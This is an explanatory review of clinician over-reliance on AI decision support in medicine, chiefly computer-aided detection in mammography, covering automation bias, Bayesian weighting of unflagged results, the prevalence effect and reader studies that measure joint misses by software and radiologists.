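# Over-reliance on AI decision support in medicine, and findings that clinician and AI both miss

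## What over-reliance on clinical AI means

Over-reliance on clinical AI means following or trusting the result of an artificial intelligence (AI) system when the clinician's own examination would have served the patient better. The clinician may be a radiologist reading a scan or a family doctor assessing symptoms. Some of the harm comes from wrong advice that the clinician accepts, and some comes from diseases that the software doesn't flag and the clinician also overlooks.

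In an invented example, a woman has a routine screening mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. A small cancer is visible as a slight distortion of the tissue. Software analyses the image first, but the cancer falls below its threshold for marking, so the radiologist receives an unmarked image. The radiologist, who still has many examinations to read, sees nothing that calls for a closer look and passes the mammogram as normal, and a year later the woman finds a lump.

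This case is an AI false negative, meaning that the AI did not flag real disease. It is also a joint miss, because the radiologist did not detect the cancer either. The mammogram alone can't show whether the radiologist over-relied on the software. The radiologist may have stopped searching early because the software flagged nothing, or the distortion may have been so slight that the radiologist would have missed it without the software too. Much of the research on over-reliance is designed to distinguish these possibilities.

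### How an AI result reaches the clinician

In the mammogram case, the result is a mark or the lack of one. Computer-aided detection (CAD) is the older name for software that marks suspicious places on an image. Here it mainly means products that predate deep learning, the training of large neural networks on examples. Other systems give a score, such as a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke. Others send an alert, suggest a diagnosis or a ranked list of diagnoses, or move a patient up or down a queue. In ultrasound, software also measures organs and fetuses automatically, and language models draft the written report, as Elnaeem (2026) describes in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*. Elnaeem considers wrong measurements especially dangerous because they look plausible.

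The form of the AI's output matters most when the AI detects no problem. A risk score still appears, and a clinician can doubt it if it is low. If the system only issues alerts, the clinician sees no result to doubt and may have no reminder that software has analyzed the patient's data.

The same software can also have quite different roles in the work:

- In concurrent reading, the clinician sees the AI result from the start.
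- As a second opinion, the result appears only after the clinician has made and recorded a first judgement.
- As a replacement reader, the AI takes the place of one of two humans. Some breast-screening programmes, Sweden's among them, have traditionally had two people read every mammogram.
- In triage, the AI sorts cases by urgency or by the amount of human attention they will get.

When AI gives a second opinion, the clinician's initial judgement is already on record, so a researcher can count the judgements that changed and check whether they changed for the better. Concurrent reading produces no such record. When AI replaces one of two readers, only one human is left to catch a cancer that the software misses. A few systems issue a result without any specialist reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the example of software that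 screens people with diabetes for eye disease. Such a system can miss disease, but no specialist is involved at that point who could over-rely on it. With all other systems, a human remains answerable for the decision. Elnaeem found no framework that shifts any part of the accountability for an imaging report to software.

### Automation bias and its origin in aviation

The idea that an automated aid can change how well people search came to medicine from aviation. By the 1990s, computers on airliners flew the aircraft, calculated fuel-efficient routes and diagnosed malfunctions. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, started from these systems and discussed "automation bias", the tendency to let an automated result replace one's own search and judgement.

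Over-reliance can lead to two kinds of error, which Skitka defines in *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s. An omission error happens when a person fails to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. A commission error happens when a person follows a wrong directive from the aid without checking other information, or despite contrary information. If the radiologist in the opening case stopped searching because the image had no mark, that was an omission error. Recalling a healthy woman for further tests because the AI marked a harmless shadow would be a commission error.

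The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical devices, including much diagnostic software, has since adopted the distinction. Its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) defines automation bias and both errors in much the same terms. It adds that the bias grows in urgent situations, where the user lacks time to consider other information. This is partly why software for time-critical decisions does not qualify for the exemption from device rules that covers some other decision support.

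Skitka's main experiment compared people working with and without an automated aid, a comparison that many later studies lack. Eighty undergraduates flew a simulated aircraft. They had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick and press a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. For half of them, an automated aid announced these events and told them what to do. The session included 100 events. The aid stayed silent on six of them, and on another six it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. The participants knew that the aid could fail and that their instruments never did.

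Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, compared with 0.18 for students who had never had an aid. Wrong directives led to more errors. Participants followed an average of 3.92 of the six, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They did this even though they underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%.

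The aid still improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. This was a good reason to recommend the aid, but anyone who looked only at the total would have missed the new errors that came with it.

In a second experiment by Skitka, two-person crews made about as many omission and commission errors as people working alone. Training that explained both kinds of error reduced the number of wrong directives participants followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not change the number of events they missed.

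The students at the simulator had instruments that were always right, so anyone who looked at them would know the answer. But a radiologist who looks carefully at a mammogram may still get it wrong.

### When agreement with a wrong AI counts

In any single case the AI's result is right or wrong, and so is the clinician's final decision. That gives four combinations.

| | Clinician's final decision is right | Clinician's final decision is wrong |
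|---|---|---|
| **AI result is right** | Both are right, whether or not the clinician checked | The clinician rejects or disregards correct advice |
| **AI result is wrong** | The clinician overrides the AI or finds what it missed | Both are wrong: a joint miss if the patient has the disease, a shared false alarm if not |

The bottom right cell can include errors that over-reliance did not cause, because clinicians also make mistakes without help, and the cases that software gets wrong are often hard for people too.

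Suppose a researcher collects 100 mammograms with cancers that the AI left unmarked. Radiologists who read them without AI miss 40, and comparable radiologists who see the AI result miss 55. All 55 are joint misses, but about 40 would have happened anyway, so the AI accounts for about 15. Reporting that radiologists "followed" the AI into error in 55% of these cases would overstate its effect more than threefold. The 15 is a net figure, so if the AI also prompted some radiologists to search harder and find cancers they would otherwise have missed, it caused more than 15 additional misses.

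The correction hardly matters in Skitka's experiment, because students without an aid missed almost nothing, but it can matter a great deal in medicine. There it can also matter for commission errors. Skitka had no comparison for these, because a person without an aid receives no directive to follow. But a radiologist without AI may recall a healthy woman for more tests because of the same shadow the software would have marked. A study of wrong AI marks therefore also needs a group that reads the same images without the marks.

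The top left cell can also include over-reliance. A clinician who accepts every AI result without looking at the patient lands there whenever the AI is right, and only when the AI is wrong can we distinguish that clinician from a colleague who checks everything.

The top right cell contains the opposite fault, under-reliance. The AI marks a real cancer, and the radiologist dismisses the mark as overlapping tissue. This is as bad for the patient as a joint miss, and it limits how much it can help to tell clinicians to trust the software less. A clinician who becomes more suspicious of AI in every case will catch more of its errors but also dismiss more of its correct findings. Trust needs to vary with the case. Sánchez uses "calibrated reliance" to mean forming a view before consulting the system, treating the output as one piece of evidence and checking any disagreement. At the other extreme,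 the output anchors the clinician's judgement and the clinician settles disagreements by deferring to it. Sánchez presents these as ends of a scale and does not claim to have observed two types of clinician.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the choice of cases

Studies of over-reliance report most of their results as sensitivity and specificity. Imagine that 10,000 women attend screening and that 80 of them have breast cancer. The radiologists recall 64 of the 80 and pass the other 16 as normal. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the reading correctly identifies, here 64 out of 80, or 80%. Among the 9,920 women without cancer, the radiologists recall 149 and clear 9,771. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the reading correctly clears, here 98.5%. (The numbers are invented, but they lie close to those that Sánchez cites from the AI arm of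 MASAI, a large Swedish screening trial.)

Nobody knows on the day of screening that these 16 women's cancers were missed. The cancers are found later, many as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a negative screening examination and the next scheduled one. Some tumours become visible only after the mammogram, so an interval cancer does not prove a reading error. But a rise in interval cancers is one of the few ways a screening programme could notice that its readers had begun to miss more.

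Sixteen missed cancers in 10,000 examinations are very few to study, so researchers often run a reader study, an experiment in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases with known diagnoses, usually with and without the AI. The cases normally form an enriched test set, which contains far more disease, or far more AI errors, than ordinary practice.

Enrichment makes the experiment feasible, but it also makes an unmarked mammogram much more likely to contain a cancer. If the software on its own reaches the same 80% sensitivity and 98.5% specificity, it leaves 9,787 of the 10,000 women's mammograms unmarked, and 16 of these contain a cancer, or about one in 600. In a test set of 80 women with cancer and 80 without, the same software leaves about 95 mammograms unmarked, and 16 again contain a cancer. That is one in six, about a hundred times the rate in the clinic. Readers who sense this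 may search harder than they would on an ordinary working day. A reader study can therefore show that an aid changes people's decisions on given cases, but estimating how many patients this affects in practice requires other data.

### How widely clinicians use such tools

By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices for sale in the United States, most of them for radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Hospitals may use some heavily and others hardly at all.

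In the American Medical Association's (AMA) 2026 survey, 81% of physicians reported using AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023, according to the AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*. Much of this use has little to do with diagnosis. The AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* reports that 39% used AI to summarise medical research and standards of care, 28% used it for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 17% used it for help with diagnosis. Help with diagnosis is the use closest to the subject here, though a summary of treatment standards can also influence a decision, and a wrong summary can mislead.

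The device count and the survey cover partly different software. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had yet authorised any device built on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. A physician who enters a patient's symptoms into a general-purpose chatbot is therefore relying on software that is not among the 1,450 devices.

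## Why a clinician may miss what the AI misses: the theory

Of the findings that both the clinician and the AI miss, the clinician would have missed some without the AI and misses others because of it. Estimating how many fall into each group takes some arithmetic.

### Sensitivity on the cases the AI catches and misses

Consider only patients who have the disease. The AI misses some share of them, *m*, and catches the rest. Let S1 be the clinician's sensitivity on the cases the AI catches, and S0 the clinician's sensitivity on the cases it misses. Overall sensitivity is the average of the two, weighted by the size of each group:

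overall sensitivity = (1 − m) × S1 + m × S0

The share of diseased patients whom both the AI and the clinician miss is m × (1 − S0).

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, used the same equation, written in terms of failures, to model a radiologist working with CAD. They came from reliability engineering, where a common problem is working out how often a component and its backup fail together.

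In an invented example, 1,000 patients have a disease and the AI misses 100 of them, so m = 0.1. Clinicians who never see the AI result find 90% of the cases the AI catches and 70% of the cases it misses. Clinicians who see the result find 95% of the cases the AI catches and 40% of the cases it misses.

| | Without the AI result | With the AI result |
|---|---|---|
| Found among the 900 cases the AI catches | 810 | 855 |
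| Found among the 100 cases the AI misses | 70 | 40 |
| **Total found** | **880** | **895** |
| Joint misses | 30 | 60 |

Detection rises from 880 to 895, but joint misses double, which a hospital that counted only detected cases would not notice. The AI helps clinicians find 45 more of the patients it flags but leads them to miss 30 more of the patients it doesn't flag. The risk has shifted towards patients whose disease the software detects poorly.

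Whether the total rises or falls depends heavily on *m*. If S1 and S0 change as in the table, the gain and loss cancel out when the AI misses about 14% of cases. If it misses 20%, detection falls from 860 to 840.

A more demanding comparison than the clinician working alone is a clinician who accepts the AI's help on the 900 flagged cases and still finds 70 of the other 100. That clinician would find 925 in total. Over-reliance therefore leads to 30 more missed cases here, even though the AI improves the total.

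Anyone who applies the equation to real images has to decide what counts as a detection. In *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter on CAD in breast screening, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues count a cancer as missed if the software marks nothing on the mammogram or marks only the wrong places. Clinicians, too, can recall a woman with cancer because of a spot that is not the cancer, and a tally of recalls would count this as a detection. When Alberdi and colleagues went back to the written reports from a British CAD study, they found that this had happened in about 13.5% of the recalls of women with cancer, as often without CAD as with it.

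### What an unflagged result is worth

Searching an unflagged image less carefully can be reasonable. In a hypothetical screening programme, 6 in every 1,000 women have breast cancer, and the AI has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. (*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a lower figure for North America, three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened.) Of 100,000 women, 600 have cancer and 99,400 do not. The AI leaves 60 of the women with cancer and 89,460 of the healthy women unflagged. So 60 of the 89,520 unflagged examinations contain a cancer, or about 0.67 per 1,000.

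The same result follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(cancer, given no flag) = (0.006 × 0.1) ÷ (0.006 × 0.1 + 0.994 × 0.9) ≈ 0.00067

When the AI doesn't flag an examination, the chance of cancer falls to a ninth of what it was. Among flagged examinations the chance is about 52 per 1,000, roughly 77 times higher than among unflagged ones. A radiologist with a fixed amount of time would be right to spend more of it on the flagged examinations. Alberdi and colleagues argue that telling readers who use CAD that a missing mark should never affect their judgement could be "normatively incorrect", because a missing mark from a good tool is real evidence. They would rather teach readers a rule of thumb that gives a missing mark roughly the right weight.

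How much weight a clinician should give an unflagged result depends on the woman's chance of cancer before the scan. The figure of 0.67 per 1,000 is an average, which applies when the clinician knows nothing else about her. If she comes in with a lump and her chance of cancer is 20% before the scan, the same unflagged result leaves it at 2.7%, or one in 37, which is too high to justify sending her home.

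Average sensitivity can also mislead a radiologist who has already noticed something. Suppose a slight distortion of the tissue suggests a 10% chance of cancer. If the AI has 90% specificity and detects 90% of cancers that look like this, a missing flag lowers the chance to about 1.2%. If it detects only half of them, the chance falls only to 5.8%, which is still a good reason to recall the patient. A radiologist who knows only the overall sensitivity will then be far too reassured about a kind of cancer that the software often misses and the radiologist needs to catch.

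Whether a radiologist should look less carefully at unflagged images also depends on how they use the time saved. Spending it on flagged images is reasonable if this finds more disease overall, as it does in the table. Using it to finish earlier is harder to defend. The 60 cancers are the only ones that a human reader can add in the unflagged group, so a radiologist who defers completely to the software there detects no additional cancers by reading those images.

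### How a missing flag could change a reading

CAD came with a procedure that should have ruled out this kind of harm. Radiologists were to read the mammogram alone, then look at the marks and examine any marked spot they had overlooked. A mark could then add a finding, but a missing mark could not remove one, so S0 would not change. Strigini and colleagues modelled this procedure but decided they could not depend on it, because it assumes that radiologists find features and judge them in separate steps, and that the marks don't affect the judging. It also assumes that radiologists keep to the prescribed order, although the set-up may not prevent them from viewing the image and marks together.

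If those assumptions fail, a missing mark can do harm in several ways, one of which is that the radiologist searches less of the image. Marks draw the eye, and a radiologist who attends to the marked places may never look at the unmarked cancer. *Mammography Study* (Hall, 2025) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which radiologists' gaze covered less of the breast when they had AI support. False marks make this worse by taking up time that could have gone to the rest of the image.

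The radiologist may instead search in the usual way but stop earlier. There is always one more place to look, so the radiologist has to decide when further looking isn't worth the time, and that decision is easier when the AI has flagged nothing. Competing work should strengthen the effect. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that people become complacent about an automated task when they have other tasks to do by hand at the same time. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians who accept a system's guidance and stop looking for confirming evidence, an effect "reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal".

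In both of these accounts the radiologist never properly sees the cancer, but a radiologist can also see it and dismiss it. Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen with an ambiguous spot. In the first, the radiologist notices the spot, is unsure, and takes the absence of a mark as reassurance. Researchers who watched radiologists at work saw them use a missing mark as a reason not to recall. In the second, the radiologist's threshold shifts before the marks appear. A radiologist who would have recalled the woman when working alone provisionally passes her, expecting the software to mark the spot if it matters. The software misses the cancer, so the provisional decision stands, even though the radiologist has followed the prescribed order and never changed a "recall" to a "no recall".

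This makes the problem hard to solve with instructions. The product's label warned users not to dismiss a finding just because the device had not marked it. As Alberdi and colleagues point out, the warning can help only readers who know they are doing this. Much of an expert's skill in reading images is pattern recognition the expert cannot put into words, and reliance on the device's marks may become part of it without anyone noticing.

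Anchoring is another possible explanation. People who start from a given number or verdict tend to adjust it too little when they consider other evidence. A doctor who sees "4% risk" before examining the patient may estimate the risk at 8%, when the same examination without the score would have led to an estimate of 20%. This explanation fits a system that displays a low score or "no findings" better than one that issues no alert, because without an alert the doctor has no number or verdict to start from.

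The remedy depends on which of these is at work. If radiologists don't look at the cancer, making them cover the whole image might help. If they look at it and dismiss it, that wouldn't help, and a rule about when they may treat a missing mark as evidence would be more useful. A count of missed cancers can't separate the two, so Alberdi and colleagues want studies to record the individual spots that readers noticed as well as their final decisions.

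### Rare diseases are easier to miss

People are also more likely to miss what they rarely find. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and it occurs even without AI. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested it in a working breast-screening service. Over nine months, they inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases, half of which contained cancer, in a session of about three hours that they knew was part of an experiment.

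The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six radiologists found the same seven in the session, and at least one radiologist found each of the other eight. So these were mostly cancers that a radiologist could see. The false alarm rate rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the session, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

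Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, since one was daily work and the other a laboratory exercise. They argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real. That seems fair, but other differences remain, such as interruptions or the length of the working day. A cleaner experiment may be impossible, because clinicians would notice at once if half of their screening mammograms showed cancer, and nobody can ask them to read thousands of normal images in a laboratory.

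The likely mechanism combines two of those described above. When targets are rare, people demand stronger evidence before they report one, and they stop searching sooner. Evans and colleagues call this "probably adaptive" in most of life, since someone who thinks they have seen a flying saucer is usually wrong. Some laboratory findings point specifically to a higher threshold for reporting. Evans and colleagues cite experiments by Gur and others in which a change in prevalence shifted radiologists' confidence ratings but not their ability to tell diseased from healthy cases. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding fake targets to a simulated screening task led participants to find more targets, but in one experiment false alarms rose almost threefold.

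An AI result changes the prevalence of cancer in the images a radiologist is reading. In the Bayes example, it splits a workload with 6 cancers per 1,000 into a flagged group with 52 per 1,000 and an unflagged group with 0.67. If radiologists respond to how rare disease is in each group, they will search the flagged images harder and the unflagged ones less hard, even if they have no particular trust in the software. How much less is unclear, because Evans and colleagues compared prevalences of 50% and 1%, and a drop from 0.6% to 0.07% may matter little to someone who already sees very few cancers. The effect of a rise in prevalence is just as uncertain. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Wolfe calculates that if AI removed half of all screening mammograms from the radiologists' workload, prevalence in the rest would only double, from about 0.4% to 0.8%. He wants to know whether readers would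 behave as if it had risen much further.

### Why people and software find the same cases hard

Joint misses can occur without any of these mechanisms. Strigini and colleagues distinguish two benefits of a second reader, human or machine. Some errors are random lapses, and two readers are unlikely to lapse on the same image. Other errors are systematic, because certain cancers are hard for a given reader every time. A second reader helps with systematic errors only if the two readers have difficulty with different cancers, which Strigini and colleagues call "diversity".

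When two readers work separately, the chance that both miss a cancer is the product of their miss rates plus a covariance, which measures how far the cases that are hard for one are also hard for the other. The errors are independent if the covariance is zero. If it is positive, the second reader catches fewer of the first reader's misses than the miss rates alone suggest.

In the invented example, clinicians without AI miss 120 of 1,000 patients, or 12%. If their errors were independent of the AI's, they would also miss 12 of the 100 cases that the AI misses. They actually miss 30 of them, without having seen the AI result. Clinicians who do see it miss 60. Of these 60 joint misses, 12 would be expected by chance, 18 come from shared difficulty, and 30 come from the AI's influence.

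Alberdi and colleagues found evidence of shared misses when they reanalysed the British CAD study, in which 50 experienced readers judged 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, with and without CAD. The software tended to mark the cancers that readers would have recalled without it, and it missed most of those they would have missed. The shared X-ray images may be enough to explain this, since dense tissue can hide a tumour from both.

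Strigini and colleagues illustrate what this means for improving the software with a numerical example, using figures they chose to be realistic in size. They class 90% of the cancers seen in the clinic as easy and the rest as difficult.

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| CAD misses | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses when CAD has marked the cancer | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses when CAD has not marked it | 18% | 90% |

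Readers with CAD then miss 18.9% of all cancers. If engineers cut the CAD miss rate on easy cancers to a tenth, the readers' miss rate falls only to 18.7%, because readers find most easy cancers with or without a mark. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%, even though only one cancer in ten is difficult. A tool with worse average sensitivity could thus be more useful than its rival if it were good at finding cancers that people overlook. Readers also miss many cancers that CAD has marked, and improving the software alone will not recover those.

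A group of "difficult" cancers may include some that are easier to detect and some that are nearly invisible, with both CAD and readers failing mostly on the nearly invisible ones. Strigini and colleagues therefore warn against reading the gap between 40% and 90% as the harm that a missing mark does to readers.

Such a gap can appear even when readers ignore CAD. In their example of easy and difficult cancers, readers who missed 14% of the easy ones and 60% of the difficult ones, with or without CAD, would miss 32% of the cancers CAD left unmarked but only 17% of those it marked, because difficult cancers make up much more of what CAD misses. The gap would make readers appear to follow the marks even though the marks had no influence on them.

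### Is trust in an unflagged result a bias of its own?

Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating clinical AI, argue that one part of this problem has gone almost unnoticed. They coin the term "AI omission trust" for the tendency to treat the absence of an alert or a low-risk score as positive evidence that the patient is safe, whether or not the clinician knows how often the system misses disease.

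They argue that the more a clinician trusts a detector, the more the clinician treats an unflagged result as evidence of health. A good track record therefore increases trust in unflagged results as well as in alerts. Time pressure also encourages the clinician to accept the result and move on. If the patient is then harmed, the record shows that the clinician overlooked something but contains no recommendation from the AI, so nobody connects the error with the software. Automation bias, in their account, requires a recommendation that someone could question. They conclude that omission trust is a separate phenomenon and that measures against automation bias will not reduce it.

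The older definition of automation bias doesn't support that contrast, because it already included omission errors in the 1990s, and Skitka measured them in the flight simulator. They have also been studied in medicine. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, for example, participants overlooked more prescribing errors when the software failed to issue an alert than when they had no software. Karraz and Shahin describe omission trust as "entirely without direct empirical investigation", which may be true of the construct exactly as they define it, but isn't true of the behaviour.

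Other researchers had drawn a similar distinction before. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer separates compliance, responding when a warning comes, from reliance, assuming that all is well when none does. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues keep the term "automation bias" for wrong advice and treat missing advice separately. The distinction is useful, and there is some evidence that the two errors respond to different remedies. In the crew experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick described earlier, training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. That is a reason to study the two halves of automation bias separately, which doesn't require a new bias.

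Karraz and Shahin's definition of omission trust seems too broad. A missing flag is positive evidence of safety, as the Bayes calculation shows. The mistake is to give it too much weight, or the same weight for every patient. A clinician who correctly takes an unflagged screening mammogram as reassuring, without knowing the AI's exact miss rate, would seem to meet the definition while doing nothing wrong.

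Karraz and Shahin's most practical claim is that no "forcing function", a rule that makes clinicians commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's, can help. They reason that when the AI flags nothing, there is no recommendation and so no moment to apply the rule. In their example, a radiology department uses AI to look for lung nodules on chest X-rays. When the AI flags a nodule, the radiologist must record an independent assessment before seeing the finding. When the AI misses a nodule and flags nothing, the rule doesn't apply, and the radiologist overlooks the nodule too.

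But this rule is badly designed. If the department requires an independent assessment only for flagged X-rays, the radiologist can infer from whether one is required whether the AI has found something. The obvious fix is to require a first reading of every X-ray and hide the AI result until the radiologist has recorded that reading, so that an unflagged result can't reassure them while they read. Alberdi and colleagues proposed something close to this for CAD, an interface that asks readers to mark every feature they intend to consider before it shows the prompts. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found fewer misses overall when participants searched first and saw the CAD marks afterwards. Karraz and Shahin recommend that in high-risk settings the software should prompt clinicians to check independently even when it has flagged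 nothing, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that there is no point at which to intervene.

Reading every case before seeing the AI result takes time, and radiologists who know that the result is coming may rush the first reading. They may also drop a finding they had marked themselves once they learn that the AI did not flag it.

The claim is stronger outside radiology. A radiologist opens every X-ray, so they can always be asked for a judgement. Software that monitors a whole ward for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, issues alerts for only a few patients. No one assesses each of the other patients for sepsis first, so a rule about the order of reading can't apply to them unless the hospital also schedules checks that don't depend on an alert.

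## Reader studies in which the aid missed real disease

To measure whether a missing flag makes clinicians miss more disease, researchers must compare S0, the clinician's sensitivity on the cases the AI misses, with and without the AI result in view. Reader studies can provide both values. Daily work rarely does, because radiologists normally read a mammogram only with the AI result or only without it.

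In this section's studies, real products missed disease on real images. Other experiments, such as *Automation Bias in Mammography* by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, deliberately show readers wrong suggestions. This lets researchers choose which cases the aid gets wrong, but it can also produce errors that no product would make.

### An unexpected result with CAD

An early sign of harm came from an experiment that Alberdi and colleagues ran to estimate how often a reader fails when CAD has failed, a figure they wanted for their reliability models. In the British CAD study that the previous section drew on, the software made no significant difference to the readers' average sensitivity or specificity. That study had too few examples for the estimate, because CAD had missed only about 15 of its 60 cancers.

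Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore compiled a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). CAD had missed 20 of the 30 cancers (the abstract gives half, but the paper's counts add up to 20). It had placed no marks on nine of these cases and had marked only the wrong places on the other 11. The set otherwise mostly resembled the earlier ones, so that readers would treat it as another set of the same kind.

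Twenty readers from the original study judged the new cases, always with CAD. They recalled 52% of the women with cancer, compared with 76% for all readers using CAD in the original study. Either the missing marks had misled them, or these cancers were hard to see. To find out which, Alberdi and colleagues gave the same cases to 19 other readers without CAD.

| What CAD did with the cancer | Readers with CAD recalled | Readers without CAD recalled |
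|---|---|---|
| Marked it correctly (10 cancers) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places (11 cancers) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9 cancers) | 21% | 46% |

Both explanations were partly right. Readers without CAD also missed more than half of the unmarked cancers, but readers with CAD missed far more. Six senior readers then reviewed the cancers knowing where they were. From their answers, Alberdi and colleagues concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Among the other unmarked cancers, readers recalled 33% with CAD and 54% without it, so excluding the six hardly narrowed the gap.

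The study's weak point is that it compares two groups of readers who were not randomly assigned, because Alberdi and colleagues added the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The readers with CAD also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers, where the software should have helped, and fewer healthy women. Neither difference was statistically significant, but together they suggest that this group was somewhat more reluctant to recall anyone. If that reluctance explains the whole nine-point gap on correctly marked cancers and had the same effect on unmarked ones, 16 points of the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers remain unexplained. Professional background does not obviously explain them, since the group with CAD included 12 radiologists and the group without it only six.

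Ten of the 20 readers with CAD returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the software had missed the same share of cancers as before. Five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting. The software had in fact correctly marked a smaller share of the cancers, so these readers had mistaken a loss of sensitivity for an improvement.

This software often marked healthy tissue, which helps explain the readers' mistake. In one evaluation it placed about two marks on the average case. A mark was therefore weak evidence of cancer, while a mammogram without any stood out. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers had learned from experience to take an unmarked case as probably normal.

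### The same readers with and without CAD

In a 2006 study, Taplin and colleagues had the same 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD, in sessions six months apart, which avoided the problem of comparing two groups, according to Patient Care's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer*. About a third of the mammograms came from women who developed breast cancer within a year, a third from women who developed it in the second year, and a third from women who stayed free of cancer.

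CAD made almost no difference to the overall detection of cancers diagnosed within a year. The radiologists found 63.2% without it and 62.0% with it. Detection of visible masses that CAD had marked was also nearly unchanged, at 82.7% without it and 83.1% with it. But detection of visible masses that CAD had not marked fell from 37.4% without it to 30.1% with it. The pattern was similar for cancers diagnosed later.

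The original British data suggest a smaller loss than either 25 or seven points. In *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (2005), Alberdi and colleagues compared each reader's decisions about the same cancer with and without CAD. On the cancers CAD missed, readers went from right to wrong 89 times when they used it and from wrong to right 73 times. On the cancers it marked, they went from right to wrong 113 times and from wrong to right 147 times. The difference between the two groups of cancers was statistically significant, so it mattered whether CAD was correct. But the net loss on the missed cancers was only 16 decisions out of about 750, or two percentage points.

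Experienced readers also disagreed with themselves, changing their verdict on a cancer in 422 of about 3,000 pairs of readings. The 73 improvements on cancers that CAD had missed can't be due to correct marks, and many of the 89 losses may be just as accidental, so counting only the losses could overstate the harm CAD caused.

Some of these recalls were based on the wrong spot, so Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, also compared the individual places that readers had marked on their paper forms. They studied the 45 cancers that at least one reader had missed. An expert identified 82 cancerous areas on the mammograms of these cases, and CAD had correctly marked 48.

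With CAD, readers marked the cancerous areas it had pointed out 1.6 percentage points more often than without it, and marked those it had not pointed out 4.7 points less often. Both changes were statistically significant, although the average effect across all areas was close to zero. This is firmer evidence than the 25-point gap between two groups, because the same people read the same images in both conditions, and in random order. The forms don't show whether readers overlooked the areas they left unmarked or saw and dismissed them, because the instructions were to mark only features that might be cancer or needed further investigation.

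### How gains and losses can cancel out

An average effect of zero can hide opposite effects on different readers, as well as on different cancers. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, looked for such effects in the same 50-reader data, describing each cancer and each reader by one number.

A cancer's difficulty, *d*, is the share of readers who missed it without CAD. It was zero for 18 of the 60 cancers, which every reader recalled. A reader's discriminating ability, *s*, combines sensitivity and specificity without CAD:

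s = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A reader who recalls women at random scores 0, and one who makes no mistakes scores 1. Recalling every woman doesn't help, because it gives full sensitivity but no specificity. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

Povyakalo and colleagues then used logistic regression, a method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, here a recall. To keep the estimate between 0 and 1, the method works with the logarithm of the odds. In simplified form, their starting equation was:

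log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a₀ + a₁d + a₂s + a₃(d × s) + further powers and products

Here *p* is the probability that a reader of ability *s* recalls a cancer of difficulty *d*, and the *a*'s are coefficients fitted to the data. The fitting procedure starts with a₀ alone and adds a term only if it improves the fit by more than a fixed penalty for added complexity. The product of *d* and *s* allows difficulty to affect good and weak readers differently. Povyakalo and colleagues fitted one equation to the readings without CAD and another to the readings with it. They estimated the effect of CAD as the second probability minus the first.

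The probability of recall fell from 0.74 without CAD to 0.51 with it when a reader with an ability of 0.76 assessed a cancer that half of readers miss. It rose from 0.66 to 0.75 when a reader with an ability of 0.51 assessed a cancer that 28% of readers miss.

To check this against the raw decisions, Povyakalo and colleagues divided the readers at an ability of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5. With CAD, the 44 less discriminating readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). The six most discriminating readers found 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder cancers with CAD (3.4 to 25.7). The gain amounts to roughly 32 extra recalls over about 1,980 decisions, and the loss to about 13 fewer over only 90. Neither effect is visible in an average over all 3,000 decisions.

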